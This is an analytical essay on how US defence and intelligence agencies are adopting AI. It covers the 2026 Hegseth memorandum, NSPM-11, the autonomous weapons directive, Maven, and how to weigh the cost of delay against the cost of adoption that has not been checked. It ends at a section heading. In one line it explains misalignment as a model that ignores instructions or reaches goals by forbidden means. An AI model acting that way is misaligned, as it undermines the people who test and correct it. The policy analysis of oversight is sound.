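# Adopting AI in intelligence and defence: moving fast while keeping verification in step

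## The two risks, the institutions and the rules they work under

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence to translate foreign speech, sort satellite images, draft reports, propose targets and plan operations. Adopting these tools carries two opposite risks. An organisation may take up a useful system too slowly and lose ground to a rival. Avoiding this takes institutional agility, the ability to take up new tools and change working habits quickly enough to matter. An organisation may also put a system to work faster than its people can check it, and then act on the system's mistakes. Preventing that takes epistemic discipline, the habit and the rules of acting on a claim only as far as someone has checked the evidence for it.

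The argument over which risk is greater has become unusually open in the United States. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". ("Department of War" has been a second name for the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).) Critics say the Pentagon cannot evaluate what it deploys, and some said so before Hegseth's memorandum. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, is quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* as saying it was "not well postured yet" to test AI. Two former Pentagon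 directors of operational testing warned in War on the Rocks (2025) that the department was losing experienced testers just as it sped up.

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend, so an imperfectly aligned model might ignore an instruction or reach a goal by forbidden means. He may have meant only that a model need not be flawless before people use it. He also did not estimate the size of either risk. His sentence covers both translation aids and target-finding tools, and it could well be right about one and wrong about the other.

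### Where AI enters the work

Intelligence analysts answer questions for people who have to make decisions, such as whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack or who finances an armed group. They work from intercepted messages, images, agents' reports and published sources. Much of this material is in foreign languages, and there is far more of it than any staff can read. Early steps include translation and triage, which means sorting the material so that a person reads the most important items first. The analyst then weighs the items against each other, forms a judgement and writes it up for a reader who will rarely see the originals. American analysts work under the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which require them, among other things, to describe how good their sources are and how sure they are of a conclusion.

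Language models can now translate, triage and write first drafts. Mistakes in the early steps are especially hard to catch because they leave so little trace. If software ranks a vital message as trivial, the analyst never opens it, and the finished assessment still looks sound.

A military commander's targeting staff starts from what the commander wants to achieve, looks for people, vehicles or buildings whose loss would serve that aim, and nominates them as targets. The staff must then confirm that each target is what they believe it to be and that the law of war permits an attack, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, plan the strike and, afterwards, assess the damage. Soldiers call the path from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. Staffs use AI near the start of the chain, to pick out likely targets from images and signals, and again in planning.

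Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe this software in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software merges sensor feeds into one picture, keeps friendly aircraft out of each other's way, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a programme of record in March 2026, giving it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. Volunteers began Ukraine's system, Delta, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

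Maven in its present role is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. The Pentagon distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons, which face the strictest review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The policy predates the current AI boom. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

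*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that phrase, a person can study the surroundings, decide to launch and then let the weapon operate without manual control. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before operational use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

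This procedure does not cover software that only nominates targets. Bondar and Mande think it should, at least once the software can go from selecting a target to attacking it without a person, because the lethal decision is then in the program and the drone only carries it out. They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can do this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update of the existing terms. Either way, a tool that leaves the decision to a person would still depend on that person to catch its errors. People can err by following a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

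Verification, in the broad sense, is any check that a system or one of its outputs is correct, whether by testing it, going back to a source or asking a second person. The formal military version is test and evaluation, in which testers find out whether a system works, first in development and then in realistic use. A system also needs an authority to operate, an official approval granted mainly on security grounds, before it may run on a government network. A program can therefore hold this authority and still give wrong answers. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence attached, that a system is good enough for a stated use. All of this is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, because they are not built for one military task and their makers replace them every few months.

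### The January memorandum

In his six-page memorandum, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models at every level of classification. Project leaders report progress monthly and had six months to give users a first demonstration.

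Several of his orders directly affect checking. He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI effort, to arrange with vendors for users to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying models. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. That appears to include the department's own directives and instructions, which hold much of the detail on testing.

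In the sentence that critics cite most, Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This can be read in two ways. A blocker to hiring is something that gets in the way of hiring, and on that reading he wanted to remove obstacles to testing. But the closing words class everything listed before them, including testing, as policies that inhibit fielding. Most readers have taken it the second way, which fits the tone of the rest of the text. Officials who want to test faster and those who want to test less can both cite the sentence in support.

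Under the memorandum, commanders find out whether a tool works by giving it to operators, collecting feedback "within days not years" and pushing out a fix. This probably works better than a long trial on a range for problems such as a clumsy interface or a drone that drifts off course. It does much less for errors that users cannot see, such as an intercepted message that never reached an analyst. The measures Hegseth ordered have the same gap. They track speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, usage and "mission impact". The nearest he came to a measure of accuracy was an order for benchmarks of model "objectivity", in a passage about ideological bias.

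His last relevant order gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services and to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The clause was soon tested when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its contract, one on use in lethal autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace the later presidential rules partly to this dispute. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth had the Pentagon designate the firm a supply-chain risk. An appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by about 1 October, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command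 for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Contracts that allow "any lawful use" of an AI product shift the burden of verification to the military, as well as raising the more commonly discussed questions of ethics and of who is in charge. A vendor's limits roughly show where the vendor does not trust its own product. Once a contract removes them, the military has to work out for itself where the product is unreliable.

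### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The policy behind these documents began with Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, explains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework issued with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI in national security, required extra scrutiny of "high-impact" uses and set minimum practices for managing risk.

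Trump rescinded all of it on 5 June 2026. The governing text is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
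- **Adaptation.** They are to adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, fitted to its intended use, and build their own where security or the mission rules that out.
- **Assurance.** They are to make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, through "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" among other means, and that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
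- **Accountability.** They may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this at every level.

The memorandum defines the four adjectives under assurance, and testers could work with most of the definitions. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended use. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. A steerable system is one whose "internal behavior" can be shaped towards set objectives, which is the hardest of the four to test because testers mostly see only what a model does.

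On paper, then, the president requires the testing that Hegseth had seemed to treat as an obstacle. Trump also told agency heads to bring their own policies into line with the memorandum, so the memorandum prevails where the two documents conflict. It lacks detailed rules for putting its principles into practice. EPIC objects that it replaces the old framework with nothing, and so tells agencies to respect rights without telling them how. That is a little too strong, because Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, but he withdrew the old rules at once and left the new ones for later.

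Opinions differ on how much changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. It also points to agreements in May with eight AI companies to deploy their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) takes a middle position, finding the language on human accountability largely intact but the layers of review before deployment gone. It sees a design problem in the drafters' assumption that speed and safety can be pursued together, whereas older practice made safety a condition for moving fast.

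### What came due in September and October

Trump set deadlines for most of this. Counted from 5 June, the 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October. The following documents matter most for verification.

| Document | Who owes it | Due | What an outsider could expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September | A public text, like the 2012 and 2023 versions |
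| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September | Perhaps a text; nothing in NSPM-11 requires publication |
| Roadmap for computing, with an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget office | 3 September | Perhaps a text; the range itself depends on money from Congress |
| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | Nothing |
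| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Nothing before White House review, and afterwards only "where appropriate" |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The same three officials | 3 October | A text after White House review, on no fixed date |

The Pentagon has always published the directive, so the lack of a public revised version by 2 December, three months after the deadline, is some evidence that the deadline was missed. It is unclear whether officials met the October deadline for the test methods and the assurance strategy, because NSPM-11 requires them only to submit both for review, which they could have done without any public record.

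The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* lists career fields for robotics by 4 December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The group that Bondar and Mande expected to form the core of such a command started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. The organisation that will field autonomous weapons at scale has a schedule and a large budget request, but the update to the rules for reviewing those weapons is overdue.

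A missed deadline is weak evidence of bad faith, and 90 days was short for a document of this kind. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had complained about the pace in a letter of 12 June (Gallego, 2026). He asked Hegseth whether so fast a revision left time to analyse the dangers, which implies that a late directive is better than a careless one. He also raised the little-discussed danger that an adversary might deliberately provoke a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country expels American forces.

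### Whether the testing is real

Both sides now say they want speed and rigorous testing. They disagree about whether rigorous testing will happen, and each has a reasonable case.

Those who put speed first point out that waiting is also dangerous. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date six months after it is written (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A Pentagon official told the same outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

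The Pentagon has also continued to issue rules on verification. An instruction in force since 8 September requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones suggests how speed and testing might be combined. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new danger. This makes a good test result the basis for early approval, which is very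 different from calling tests a blocker. However, counter-drone equipment is easier to test than a language model, because it either stops the drone or doesn't.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, gives the most sympathetic reading of NSPM-11. In his view, the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards without trading one for the other, and the government is building the means to trust a technology that it buys from others and cannot make itself. He adds that the value of a standard depends on how well it can be verified.

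The critics' doubts start from that condition and concern people and follow-through more than wording. Three of ten project officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Horowitz approves of much of the text but sees its main problem as the gap between the words and what people believe about their implementation. Waivers add to these doubts, and not only at the Pentagon. In September, the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including those on prohibited uses, as long as law and government-wide policy permit, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

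Congress's timetable fits badly with the Pentagon's. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of the major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool used by a small targeting cell could fall outside the requirement. Basumallik and colleagues point out that new frontier models appear many times a year. Under the January rule each can reach military users within 30 days, so several generations may be released and replaced before the framework exists. The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further on autonomous weapons, the Senate's in more detail than the House's, but their passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

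Secrecy limits what outsiders can establish about how carefully agencies test their AI. Both the January memorandum and NSPM-11 provide for classified annexes, and the test methods may also be secret. Agencies may be testing far more carefully than the public record suggests, but they may also have failures unknown to outsiders. Members of Congress can see somewhat more. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and must send them an unclassified notice, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving it.

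## Estimating what slow adoption costs

Nobody can judge Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk without some estimate of what slowness costs. That estimate has to start from how well people do the work now, counting their mistakes and the material they never get to. A tool that makes errors may still improve on current practice, and one that shines in a demonstration may be worse than the experienced staff it is meant to help. In rough terms:

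*cost of delay = months of delay × (monthly harm under the present process − monthly harm with the tool)*

Harm here means missed items, wrong conclusions and staff hours, including the hours people spend checking the tool. If the tool increases harm, the result is negative, meaning the delay was beneficial.

In a hypothetical case, a unit intercepts 10,000 messages a day, of which ten matter. Its linguists have time to read 1,000 and recognise nine in ten of the important messages they open. If they choose what to read at random, they find 0.9 important messages a day on average. Triage software that puts seven of the ten into their reading pile raises this to 6.3. The software still leaves out three important messages a day, but without it the unit misses 5.4 more. Real linguists do not choose at random, though. If they know which telephone numbers to follow and already get six of the ten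 into the pile, they find 5.4, and the same software adds only 0.9. The loss from waiting is then five-sixths smaller. Most disputes about delay are probably about how well units do without the software, and few people in those disputes have measured it.

The U.S. Air Force measured one such cost in an experiment called DASH-3, in which people and AI tools drew up courses of action, meaning plans for a commander to choose between. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the human plans took about 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid. The AI tools produced plans up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard. The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against the people's overall figure, and the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the results as initial.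 Even so, a commander who refused any tool with a 3% failure rate would have kept a human process in which about half the plans fell short of that standard.

Some critics reject this kind of comparison altogether. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) excludes average human performance as a standard for defence systems, because AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. Beating the average person is indeed not enough to make a weapon safe, but the harm from delay is by definition measured against what would happen otherwise. The way AI fails does affect how to make that comparison. Analysts with different habits make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them, whereas one model running in twenty offices can make the same mistake in all of them at once. An estimate should therefore include the worst plausible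 day as well as the average one.

### How waiting does harm

The clearest harm of slow adoption is a warning that arrives too late to use. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes analysts who can get machine-generated correlations in seconds but then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sourcing and for managers to approve the product. Suppose finding and drafting a warning takes six hours and the remaining steps take thirty. Software that cuts the six hours to one shortens the total from 36 hours to 31. If the attack comes after 24 hours, the warning is late either way, and an agency that had put off buying the software would be no worse off in this case.

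The estimate changes when analysts have more material than they can review. The same essay describes a National Security Agency program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the few intercepts that matter among millions. Without such software, most of the intercepts would go unheard, however fast the approvals. An agency can find out whether review or approval is its bottleneck by timing each stage of its past warnings. Those records would be classified, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone keeps them.

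Slow adoption also leaves cleared staff with poorer software at work than they have at home. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that employees already used AI in their private lives but that it "just wasn't available at work", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That was an overstatement, because the Air Force began offering NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. The gap is wider for people who handle secrets. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, still described the spread of frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks as something to come, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Replacing an old tool does not always help. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a defence official complained that it could do less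 than NIPRGPT, which the department was about to shut down, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025).

People who lack a good approved tool may use an unapproved one. Air Force leaders built NIPRGPT partly because they feared that troops would put sensitive data into public chatbots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. They had some reason to fear this, since personnel told DefenseScoop that colleagues had been using commercial models for award citations, performance reviews and orders before GenAI.mil existed. The risk rises as public tools improve, even if nothing changes inside the agency. An agency could estimate it by counting visits to public chatbots on its own network before and after it offers an approved alternative, though the count would miss use on personal phones. An approved tool reduces the risk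 but doesn't end it, because users still paste in more than they should.

The harm that takes longest to appear is that an institution without experience of AI never learns to judge it. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research group Forethought, that using AI well builds expertise, which makes the next system easier to use well, so early adopters pull ahead. If the best systems improve by more each year than the last, an agency that stays two years behind falls further behind in capability. An agency that has put adoption off may also have to rush it in a crisis, with no time to test and nobody on staff who knows what to test for. Cautious officials should take this last part of her argument most seriously, because it means slow adoption can itself lead to unverified adoption.

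Vaintrob is writing mainly about the civilian government. She notes that the Defense Department already accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so her evidence of a gap with the private sector, such as the rarity of AI jobs in public-sector advertisements, applies only partly to the military. Since she wrote, federal adoption has sped up but remains concentrated in a few large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Vaintrob accepts that haste could backfire, though one reader of the forum version of *The AI Adoption Gap* thought she gave too little space to the dangers, including government dependence on AI.

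A late adopter can skip whole generations of software, as the Pentagon did when it dropped NIPRGPT for Google's Gemini, but it cannot buy a sense of when to trust the output. The best public example of people learning this is the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers helped to develop the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recounts that the soldiers at first doubted that AI was useful for artillery. With practice they learned to spot when an algorithm's accuracy was slipping, and switched it off. When a change in the weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it.

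Those soldiers practised on exercises in which somebody knew where the targets were and could correct their mistakes. A person who uses a chatbot to summarise cables gets no such correction, and after a year may be more fluent with the tool but no better at judging it. So an agency that counts lost experience as a harm of delay should count only experience in which people find out when they are wrong.

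### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold reduction in staff.

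The corps reached this point through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, discarding the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and shooting. They started with simulations and worked up to live rounds against practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so users soon tried each new version. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the effort by the efficiency of targeting rather than by whether the software met its development milestones.

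Probasco studied how the corps built the system, and she says the details of Maven and its use were not her focus and would have been inappropriate to publish. She drew on anonymous interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one interim exercise. She does not define the "performance" that the two cells shared or give either cell's rate of wrong or missed targets. That omission matters because Maven was much worse than human analysts at recognising objects in the corps's own evaluations as of 2024.

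The two cells also worked in different conditions. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, among civilians and against an enemy who hid, while the corps was firing at practice targets with the benefit of twenty years of improvements in satellites, networks and precision weapons. Much of what Maven gave the corps was also not AI in the narrow sense. It gave artillery staffs direct access to satellite data that had been hard to get, and it replaced a manual chain of requests and permissions with a digital one. The corps would still have had those gains if it had adopted the AI later, provided that it got the rest of the software. It is also hard to say how many people the figure of 20 represents, because vendors' engineers worked beside the soldiers, at least 21 companies contributed, and Probasco does not say whether the earlier total included comparable support.

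The right way to estimate the cost of delay is to compare the same corps with and without Maven, in the same year and on the same targets. Without Maven, the corps would have handled fewer targets or handled them more slowly, rather than hiring 2,000 people, and the cost would have depended on how much the missed or delayed targets mattered. The staffing figure is good evidence that a small cell can now do the volume of work that once took a very large one, which is an important change. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a similar figure for volume, a tenfold rise in the targets that American forces could strike in a day, but neither figure measures how good the targets were.

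### What GenAI.mil's user counts measure

Pentagon officials' favourite evidence of progress is the growth of GenAI.mil. At the Hudson Institute on 12 June 2026, Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and that 1.5 million people now used AI "every day", but both numbers are doubtful.

Mazol gave the same figure of 80,000 for an earlier date, the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. The number may come from the Air Force, which announced that just over 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, in 2024. By the time NIPRGPT closed, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, an Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Starting from 700,000, the number of people who had tried a government chatbot roughly doubled in six months, whereas Michael's figures imply a nineteenfold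 rise.

The Department of War counted 1.6 million people who "have used" the platform in its first six months, which includes anyone who logged in once. In September, Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million and thought that about half a million of them used it nearly every day. Half a million is a third of Michael's figure and about one in six of the department's staff. The volume of use was also modest. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts by May. That averages 44 each since the launch, or about two a week, though people who joined late had less time to use it.

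The latest user counts disagree. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million by 2 July, so it barely changed over the summer. But in the same week as Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. One of these two figures must be out of date or count something else, such as visits.

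Better usage counts would still not show a benefit, because people were ordered to log in. Hegseth told every member of the department to work the tool into their routine "immediately", and the Navy made it the mandated platform for all its users, as Vincent reported. Officials' evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal. Michael described drafting in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200. Another official said his team had used the tool to write its best report in five years (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*), but the team was judging its own work.

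Michael's example allows a rough estimate. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If every one took 200 hours and the tool saved 195 of them, the saving would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 150 full-time staff. That is useful, but in a department of three million it is hardly a reason to skip a check. If instead each of the half-million daily users saved 20 minutes a day, the saving would equal the work of about 20,000 full-time staff. The estimated loss from delay therefore varies by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on how many minutes an ordinary user saves after checking the output. Officials have published no measurement of that figure.

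The department could measure the effects of slow adoption cheaply because it is already extending frontier models to its classified networks in stages. It could choose at random which of several comparable offices go first, then compare their backlogs and turnaround times with those of the offices still waiting. Reviewers could also grade samples of work from both groups without knowing which had the tool. Six months of this would give a better estimate of what is lost by waiting than user counts would.

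### The missed demonstrations

Serious harm from delay is a reason to check less only if checking causes the delay. The Pentagon's seven pace-setting projects partly test whether it does, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive rules in their way and their first demonstrations were due in July 2026. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the department missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

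This is a single commentary, and its second claim is too strong. In late June the department publicly launched Agent Network, the battle-management project, with testing still to come (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). It had also picked 25 companies for an event in its Swarm Forge project (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Neither announcement was a demonstration, but the department may have held demonstrations privately, since much of this work is secret.

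If the deadline did pass, either the board was slow to waive the rules or something else was slowing the projects. The War on the Rocks commentary names five shortages, and three of them have little to do with checking. The department lacks machine-learning engineers, and new ones may wait most of a year for a security clearance. It lacks computing power, and accrediting its own facilities takes six to eighteen months. It often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts left the rights with vendors. The other two shortages, authority to operate and the capacity to evaluate models, do concern checking, but the second is a shortage of checkers, which abolishing the checks would not fix.

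Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", meaning computing capacity. Anyone who blames testing for a delay should therefore show how long the system would have waited without it. If a test takes three months and the computers to run the model arrive in six, the test adds no delay as long as it starts at once.

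### Fielding first or spreading widely

The argument that rivals will adopt first makes the other costs urgent. Stanley responded to calls for slower AI development by telling an audience in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." Plumb, who once held Stanley's job, and Horowitz make a more careful case in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They think that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and that the Pentagon, like many large organisations, runs successful pilots and then fails to spread them.

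This argument is about breadth of adoption, and it supports different policies from an argument about being first. Being first sometimes matters most, as when exploiting a flaw in an enemy's network that the enemy will fix once someone uses it. An army that fights with a new tool also learns from it sooner, as Bondar and Mande argue about Russia. But the first user of a general-purpose technology often gains less than the one who reorganises around it. Britain first sent tanks into battle in 1916, but the German army of 1940 gained most from them, despite having fewer than its opponents, because it had built whole divisions around them and fitted them with radios.

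Plumb and Horowitz's own example fits this pattern. The Pentagon's program to connect its operations centres around the world, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, took eighteen months to produce a first working version and six more to spread worldwide. They attribute the speed to changing the working process along with the technology. The War on the Rocks commentary also argues that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, and that operators use what they trust and bypass what they do not. One senior enlisted airman told DefenseScoop that he would not use GenAI.mil until someone told him how to use it and in which workflows. He is only one person, but a force of people like him would have AI available on every desk and little adoption. If broad integration decides the competition, tests that operators trust are part of how to achieve it.

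NATO has also taken up the race argument. At The Hague in June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members should generally adopt new technological products within 24 months. A limit in months can be checked, but it measures only how fast governments buy a product, which can then sit unused.

People cite the evidence about China with more confidence than it supports. Plumb and Horowitz write of the "accelerating pace of Chinese adoption" without giving a figure for it. They expect China to subsidise its national champions, steal intellectual property and use American chips where export rules allow. Michael thinks China has worse chips than the United States but plenty of electricity and no local opposition to data centres. These points bear on how much AI China could run, but they don't show how many Chinese units use it, for what, or whether it works for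 them. A shortage of good chips is only one of the things that might hold those units back. American intelligence agencies may well have better evidence, but officials do not cite any when they make the argument about China in public.

Khlaaf and West go further and call the arms-race case for fast military adoption unsubstantiated. They argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon. They also think haste could weaken the United States, since an adversary could exploit insecure models wherever the military had built them in. Their doubts about whether military AI works look too broad after DASH-3, in which the best tool beat people on both speed and validity. But they are right that evidence is missing, because a claim to be "falling behind" needs a measure on which one side is behind.

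A usable measure would start with a particular task, such as finding a mobile missile launcher and getting a decision about it. It would record how long ordinary units take and how often they are wrong, because the best units train with vendors' engineers at their side. To measure the gap with China, the Pentagon could run an exercise in which the opposing force has the tools that intelligence analysts believe Chinese units actually have. American units would go through it twice, once with a new system and once with their present methods. Half should use the new system first and half second, so that practice does not distort the result. The difference in targets found, losses and mistakes would be the harm of not having the system. The harm from a three-month test would be three months of that difference, weighted by the chance that a war starts in that time. It would usually be small for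 a back-office chatbot, but for a drone defence at a base already under attack it could be large enough to justify fielding the system while the tests continue.

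## Estimating what unverified adoption costs

An organisation that fields a system while the tests continue accepts whatever errors the tests have yet to find. It can estimate the cost of this in much the same way as the cost of waiting:

*expected harm = items handled × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that checkers miss × harm from each*

Suppose a targeting staff nominates 1,000 targets a day and 1% of them, or 10, are wrong. At 5,000 a day the same error rate produces 50 wrong nominations, and the staff would have to cut the rate to 0.2% to get back to 10. The error rate must fall as fast as the pace rises for harm to stay level, and even this assumes that checkers catch the same share of errors at the higher pace. If they catch nine in ten wrong nominations at 1,000 a day, one gets through. If they are so rushed at 5,000 a day that they catch only seven in ten, 15 get through,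 so a fivefold rise in pace has led to a fifteenfold rise in harm.

The error rate may change with the pace. Better software can lower it, but a staff usually nominates its clearest targets first, so the five-thousandth target probably rests on thinner evidence than the first. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Washington in July 2026 that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If a staff in that position still feels pressure to keep up its numbers, it will have to accept weaker targets.

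Commanders like to publicise the first quantity in the formula. They have published very little about the other three.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

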